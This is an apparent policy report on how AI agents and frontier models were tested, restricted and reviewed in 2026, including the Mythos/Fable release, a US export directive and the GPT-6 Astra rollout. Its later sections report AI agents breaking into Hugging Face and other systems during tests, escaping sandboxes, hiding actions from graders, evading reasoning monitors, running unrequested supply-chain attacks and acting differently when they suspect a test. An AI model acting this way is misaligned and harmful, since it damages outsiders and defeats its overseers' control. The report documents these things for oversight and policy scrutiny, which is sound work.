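The Index counts only what companies disclose, and a company may test its agent without publishing the results. Companies that sell to other businesses may share results privately with customers. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. More would probably have done so if many had good results to report. Customers who can't see a test also can't judge whether it covered their intended use of the agent.

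### Why testing the model isn't enough

Most of these agents use models with published system cards. Those cards are useful, and there are few enough model families for evaluators to study each one closely. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and what it reads.

OpenAI's tests of Operator show how much an agent's results can depend on its instructions and interface. Asked to load a software package and start a server, Operator failed all ten attempts with the ordinary instructions, but the same model succeeded in 90% of attempts with more detailed ones. GPT-4o succeeded 86% of the time at creating a Bitcoin wallet, whereas Operator, which OpenAI had built on GPT-4o, succeeded only 10% of the time when working through the screen. An evaluator who saw only one of these results could badly misjudge what the technology can do.

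Test results can overstate or understate an agent's risks and abilities. The prompt-injection results for ChatGPT agent cover the model alone, without the monitors and other protections, so they probably make the finished product look less safe than it was. OpenAI warns that its results for dangerous abilities are a lower bound, because the model might achieve more with different surrounding software or longer attempts. An agent with web access can also look up the answers to a test, so a high score may not show that it could have worked them out.

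Realistic tests of agents are also risky. OpenAI told Operator's outside red teamers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so some testers built fake websites and mailboxes instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the red teamers' findings might not capture the worst real-world risks. Tests with real internet access would be more informative but could harm outsiders. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

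Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents introduces "a lot more sources of variance". Often no single company can see all of them. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents that run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't know what a particular business will ask its agent to do, HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. Even if each company tests its own part, the combined system can still fail.

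Agents also change after release. A user who can switch 20 connectors on or off has more than a million possible combinations, and an email connector that is harmless alone may become a way to leak files once the agent can also read the company's documents. Testers can concentrate on the most dangerous pairs, such as access to private data combined with a way to send it out. But with an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, the owner may choose the model, connections and permissions, so the exact agent doesn't exist until the owner sets it up on their computer.

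## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6: selected customers and government review first

By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI usually put a new language model on general sale the day they announced it. In 2026, however, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain or defend important software, and OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to partners it had identified to the US government. These restrictions added a step between internal use and general release, and the government soon had a say in who could take part.

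| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits it to roughly 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations, and President Trump signs an executive order on testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
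| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6, and some US organisations regain Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only |
| 12 October | Britain says its testers have access to the latest models |
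| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

### A head start for fifty organisations

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is very good at finding flaws in software. By the day of the announcement it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers could exploit the same flaws that defenders want to fix, so Anthropic gave defenders access first, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

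Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting its staff use it widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier internal versions. In one training episode, the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the grader. Limiting the release does not prevent such incidents, because they happen before any customer has the model.

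UK AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The range tests how far a model gets when each step depends on the ones before, which a puzzle about exploiting a single flaw can't test. As with other long agent tasks, a modest gain in reliability per step can greatly increase how much of an attack someone could hand over to the model. A simulation can't show how the model would perform against a particular company's security staff.

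By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

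### Fable 5: the same ability behind a filter

In the same post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it could offer this level of ability to everyone only with very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and called its safeguards robust enough for general use. A security team that relied on the post to judge how long it had to prepare would have had a week. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced by 2 June.

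Fable 5 came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after its staff began using that model. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners the same day with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

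Every such filter trades missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose a classifier estimates how likely each request is to be harmful. Blocking everything above 50% would let many disguised attacks through, while blocking everything above 5% would catch more of them but also stop many honest programmers. Anthropic made Fable 5's filter stricter than any it had used before. It wanted a "safety margin", so that a user who slipped slightly past the filter would probably get only harmless help.

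An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden help. But Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. That result is more worrying, since attackers can take as long as they like. Anthropic thought that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough to detect, and began keeping customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help find them.

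### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. The directive ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

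According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company published a fuller account 18 days later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The government issued the directive after learning of their report.

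Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If that is right, the directive did little to keep the demonstrated abilities from foreigners, who could get them from Kimi, a Chinese model. But the government may have worried that the method, which got past the filter on easy requests, might with more work get past it on dangerous ones. Anthropic answered that the method only got through the filter's safety margin, which blocks routine defensive work as a precaution. The detailed public explanation of the government's reasons comes from the company it acted against, so outsiders cannot properly weigh the two sides.

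Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the length of the interruption as two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives it as three.

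According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff to help with testing, and warn them promptly of serious jailbreaks. It presented these promises as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. That may well be true, but Anthropic was not in a strong position to refuse while its best model was offline.

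Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would cover how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have given the government a reason to wait for a comparison with weaker models before acting.

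### GPT-5.6: "customer by customer"

On 24 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model to a short list of partners first. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the request grew out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. She called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

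Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Two days later, OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which does not imply that officials had to approve it. Neither statement indicates whether officials turned anyone down. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received access through Amazon's cloud service. The total may have been higher, because OpenAI also offered the preview through its own API and Codex.

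The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI seems to have expected a gap of a couple of weeks, according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

During the preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with ordinary work. In higher-risk cases, if a classifier flags a potentially dangerous answer, GPT-5.6 may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. Trusted partners can report needless delays and refusals, but they are unlikely to include anyone trying hard to misuse the model, so such a preview is a weak test of whether the safeguards stop attackers.

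OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 using outside human testers and automated attacks by its own models. The automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, equivalent to running a thousand A100 chips for about 29 days. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 could attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete, working attack on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety rules.

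OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It called the limited preview a "short-term step" and argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems.

### A voluntary order and unpublished tests

The government was still working out its rules when it made this request. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

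Cooperation under the order is therefore voluntary for developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security agencies write a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold to be "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. General release can come later.

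The period of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so it would also cover a developer that handed over a model two days before sending it to partners.

Mythos Preview came out before the order, and Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after the order. GPT-5.6 can't have gone through the finished process either, because a White House official announced only on 3 August that the administration had finalised the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

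By September the White House still hadn't published the framework. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release results, or even say which companies took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the review "productive", but he didn't say what the reviewers found. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

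It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model on published questions and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. Neither risk is a reason to hide which models the government tested, how long it had them or whether they passed.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and specialists, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The article concedes that adding another assessor would take more time. With a limit of 30 days, this would shorten the testing unless the developer agreed to wait.

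### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

UK AISI has no legal right to see a model before release and depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September only to a set of American organisations, and UK AISI was not among the testers. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports outside testing by METR and the strongest overall hacking ability of any models Anthropic had released. UK AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the model's filters would make that ability harder to measure.

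On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". In June, however, Anthropic had said that both the US government and UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Both accounts can be true only if the US government tested Fable 5 first and left UK AISI time to test it before release.

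It is less clear how the request affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the news as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but neither company had replied to the publication's questions.

There is a security argument for giving the American government access first, because officials will want to repair any flaws a new model can find in their systems before more people have the model. But making UK AISI, an allied government's testing body, wait also delays a second team's search for faults the first may have missed. UK AISI had found a promising line of attack on Fable 5's safeguards, while a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak.

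The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking, NDTV Profit reported. When journalists asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

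Access resumed in practice. Anthropic released two more versions of one underlying model on 9 November, the date given in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Three outside groups, UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, had tested the model beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

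Anthropic ran its own tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, the model could solve the problem only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But both new versions were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, so some of the improvement could come from the model behaving differently when it suspects one. Giving evaluators more weeks with the same scenarios wouldn't show whether it does.

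### What a head start is worth

The strongest evidence for limited release is the number of flaws the Glasswing partners found. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that more than 48,000 software vulnerabilities are now published each year (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). That is about 7,400 in eight weeks. In roughly the same time, about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic rated as serious. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since flaws are found well before they are published, but the gap suggests that the partners had plenty of work.

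Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking the reports, telling the people responsible for the software and distributing repairs. An organisation that finds a thousand flaws but repairs only a hundred before the model's abilities spread is still exposed to the other nine hundred. A head start should therefore count as useful only when repairs reach users, which the number of flaws found doesn't measure.

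Boehm thought a limited release did little for the industry as a whole. When only 200 organisations have such a model, he said, "it barely moves the needle". Anthropic's own estimate partly supports him, because the company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools like these. Two hundred partners are at most about 0.1% of that number. But Anthropic chose many partners because others rely on their code. If the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, even without access to Mythos.

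Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work on Firefox with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of vulnerability discovery. His comments appeared with the launch of the new model, so they aren't an independent evaluation. If they are accurate, the one head start in April isn't enough, and defenders need access to each new generation before attackers get it.

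The time available may also be short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Twenty-four days later, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, while using about a third as much output. A second company therefore had a similar ability within 80 days of Mythos Preview's announcement, though one rival on one benchmark doesn't prove the forecast wrong. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as UK AISI estimates, a freely downloadable equal would appear between August and November 2026. Holding Mythos back for a year would therefore have protected few people in the last months of that year.

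### Who chooses, and who can check

With early access to the model, Glasswing partners could search their products for flaws months before competitors outside the scheme, and the developer decided which companies were important enough to join. Under the executive order, the government also helps select trusted partners, but the Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for that status. A small water company that is left out can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or was never considered.

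By November Anthropic had widened access somewhat. Security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Claude Enterprise customers outside those programmes could use it to scan their code through a separate product, Claude Security. The public version, Fable 5.2, also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. In April the company had restricted the whole model, but by November it was mainly restricting who could use it without the filters. This much narrower limit depends on the filters working.

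Nationality was a poor basis for deciding who could safely have access. Glasswing had just invited organisations in more than 15 countries when the June directive cut off every foreign national. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 days, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. Those partners may have kept the older Mythos Preview, since the directive didn't cover Anthropic's other models. Even so, a flaw in a widely used program is as dangerous to a hospital in Seoul as to one in Chicago, and an attacker who breaks into a foreign supplier may be able to reach its American customers.

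Events in June also show that calling government review "voluntary" does not establish how free a company is to refuse it. On 2 June the government said it would ask developers for access, and on 12 June it used export controls to take a model off the market. When OpenAI was deciding whether to accept a government "request" in late June, it would have known that the government had this power. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a more predictable process. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with transparent rules based on technical facts. OpenAI asked for a repeatable procedure for future releases.

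Until such rules exist, a developer can also decline the tests, hand over a model only days before release, or release it before the reviewers are satisfied, and the public may never find out. CBS News found no requirement for developers or reviewers to disclose this.

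## GPT-6 Astra: use and harm before release

Government review and limited release both check a model shortly before customers get it. But developers train, test and use their models long before that, and some of the harm in 2026 happened then. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. Astra was not involved in the attack, but the incident changed how OpenAI trained, tested and used the model before release.

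| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from Astra's rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An OpenAI agent in training leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents | 114 before |
| Late May | OpenAI staff notice such messages and forbidden internet access | About 100 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 54 to 52 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 49 before |
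| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 44 before |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have "Critical" hacking ability | 27 before |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | 16 before |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports on the attack | 8 before |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical | 2 before |
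| 3 September | Rollout begins, with advanced cyber functions restricted | 0 |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes its findings on simulated attacks | 25 after |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes results from a harder test | 89 after |

### Which models attacked Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main attacker was Internal Model 1, a research model that the company had built for internal use and never planned to release. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general sale, also took part and copied private test data into a public dataset.

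The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. When working on these, agents looked for help outside the test and found a way to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among these 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the others.

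Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted. But they had read a public description of the test and concluded that they needed more, so they kept going for days without gaining any points.

An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how serious the problem was. They repaired the affected service, which also erased the messages, and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

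A safety test before release would not have prevented this, because Internal Model 1 had no release to trigger one. Such a test might also have made GPT-5.6 Sol look too safe, since customers get a better-protected version than the one OpenAI was testing. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack nearby systems fell more than 100-fold in some tests. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system after the attack, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

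OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June, and most of the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### Astra before its release

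On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen short of. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help.
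- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

This is the best evidence from Astra that a test at release can come too late. If OpenAI had waited until launch week to test for hacking ability, it would have kept training and running the model for almost four weeks without those extra controls. During that time, someone could have stolen the weights, or the model could have attacked other systems from inside the company.

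OpenAI paused only part of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while some smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, six days before Astra's rollout. It separately locked away the weights of Internal Model 1.

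OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the attack, it had monitored many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not every test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system raises a top-priority alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, which could tempt a company under commercial pressure to cut back on it.

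OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests of the model's behaviour that had to come before staff could use Astra, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff got it as a coding agent. The section on internal deployment doesn't give the date staff began working with Astra or how many did. OpenAI was testing the model by early August, but outsiders can't calculate how long staff used it before release.

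### What the public knew at the rollout

By 3 September, OpenAI had publicly announced the attack, the pause and the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had also explained that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber functions at first. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) notes that the rollout began with selected organisations.

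The system card, published the same day, added results from outside testers, and its contents list includes sections by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, later reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at a set of long hacking scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI tested Astra before the release but did not publish its own account until 28 September. It gave the model a security task in a simulated internet. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means inserting harmful code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for this, and the targets were outside the task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally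 completed such attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to forbid all targets except a list of local ones.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person.

The finding was not entirely new on 28 September, because the security company Socket had already used the system card to discuss it in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Customers could therefore learn of the result when the rollout began but had no time to consider it beforehand, and UK AISI's own post followed 25 days later.

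### Why two tests of Astra disagreed

OpenAI's tests had suggested that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added honeypots, tempting targets that a model should not attack, to the hardest tasks from the July test. Sol targeted them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI's test closely resembled a failure the company already knew about and had been working to prevent, whereas UK AISI tested a different situation. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to add that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. The models' skill also affects the results. A supply-chain attack has many steps, so a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, even if it is no more likely to start one. But skill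 can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI found that Astra also carried out more unauthorised activity in general.

UK AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks in the released product. It also warned that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. UK AISI's figures therefore don't predict how often the released product would attack someone.

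OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work gives a better idea of everyday behaviour. Socket reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra used a credential it had found to read workplace messages. Astra improves on Sol, but a large developer may give its agents enough work for rare failures to happen regularly. At Astra's rate in the simulation, a million similar tasks would be expected to produce about 630 flags.

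The system card reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though the company found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Astra's control over its reasoning is especially worrying for internal use because the monitors OpenAI added after July depend partly on what the model writes there.

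A harder test came out on 1 December. UK AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical run took Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. The network had no human defenders, the model's safeguards were off, and a configuration mistake gave the model an easier start than UK AISI intended.

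This agreed with the Critical rating that OpenAI had given Astra three months earlier. However, evaluators can measure an ability before release only if they already have a hard enough test. Henry de Zoete, the head of UK AISI, said the institute had expected the Zero Energy series to last much longer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

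### From break-in to disclosure

The July attack was one of several in 2026. Sometimes the public heard within days, and sometimes only after months.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 5 and 10 days from the start |
| UK AISI's own tests | 25–28 July | 4 August | 10 days from the start |
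| Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July | Up to about four months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Late September | About three to four months |

OpenAI was slow to disclose its role in the Hugging Face break-in mainly because it did not notice the break-in sooner. Its security alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI linked the alarm to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day, so a rule requiring companies to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would have made almost no difference. Staff had seen an earlier warning in the agents' behaviour in late May, but OpenAI did not describe it publicly until 26 August.

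UK AISI had a similar problem during safety testing. In 122 attempts at two cyber tasks, it found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet, some aimed at real people, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions failed, and UK AISI knew of no real harm. It was still investigating in October, when it published posts on a more secure testing environment and on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

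Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests back to April. Google and Meta have also disclosed breaches.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal in June and accessed files that weren't public. The government learned of it in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed it late that month, Help Net Security reported.

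### What counts as internal use

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers and evaluators relied too heavily on tests just before release. It warned that even before those tests, someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model itself could pursue goals its developer didn't intend. METR recommended predicting a model's abilities before training and testing it during training. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later was an example of a model pursuing unintended goals before release.

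The best reply is that release still multiplies many risks. A company may have thousands of staff, who are easier to identify and stop, while a popular product has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom want to make weapons or sexual deepfakes. This is a good reason to keep testing before release, but it does little to answer METR. Thieves need only one copy of the weights, which they can steal before release, and an agent can also escape its test environment before the model has any customers.

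Delaney and colleagues found that developers usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. However, developers can keep a model they never release in internal use for as long as they like.

Researchers define internal use differently. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research count a system as internally deployed once it is available only within the company that developed it. Delaney and colleagues include testing and revision before release. Kwon and Casper focus on work such as automating research, speeding up business processes and handling confidential data.

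The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test rather than doing work for OpenAI, so a law that covered only models in productive use would have missed them. Covering every model a company can run would bring in thousands of small experiments. A sensible rule might depend on what the model can do and which tools it has, regardless of whether staff call the activity a test.

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how American and European rules from 2025 handle internal use. The rules are often unclear about whether they cover it. They tend to rely on assessments made at a single point in time, although a developer may keep changing a model it uses internally. Regulators also depend on the developer for nearly all their information about internal use.

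The EU's AI Act illustrates the first weakness. It covers a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, including for its own use. But it exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research, and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examines the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment. An agent that writes code for a company's products seems fairly clearly to be in service, but one that helps design the next model may count as research, even though it could be more dangerous. The Act also might not cover a model that an American company runs only on its own computers in the United States.

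Outsiders know about Internal Model 1 because it attacked someone. Developers have begun to publish a little more about internal deployment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, as Astra's did. But a system card normally appears when a model is released, so the public would get no such account of a model that stays inside the company.

### Shelved and postponed models

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

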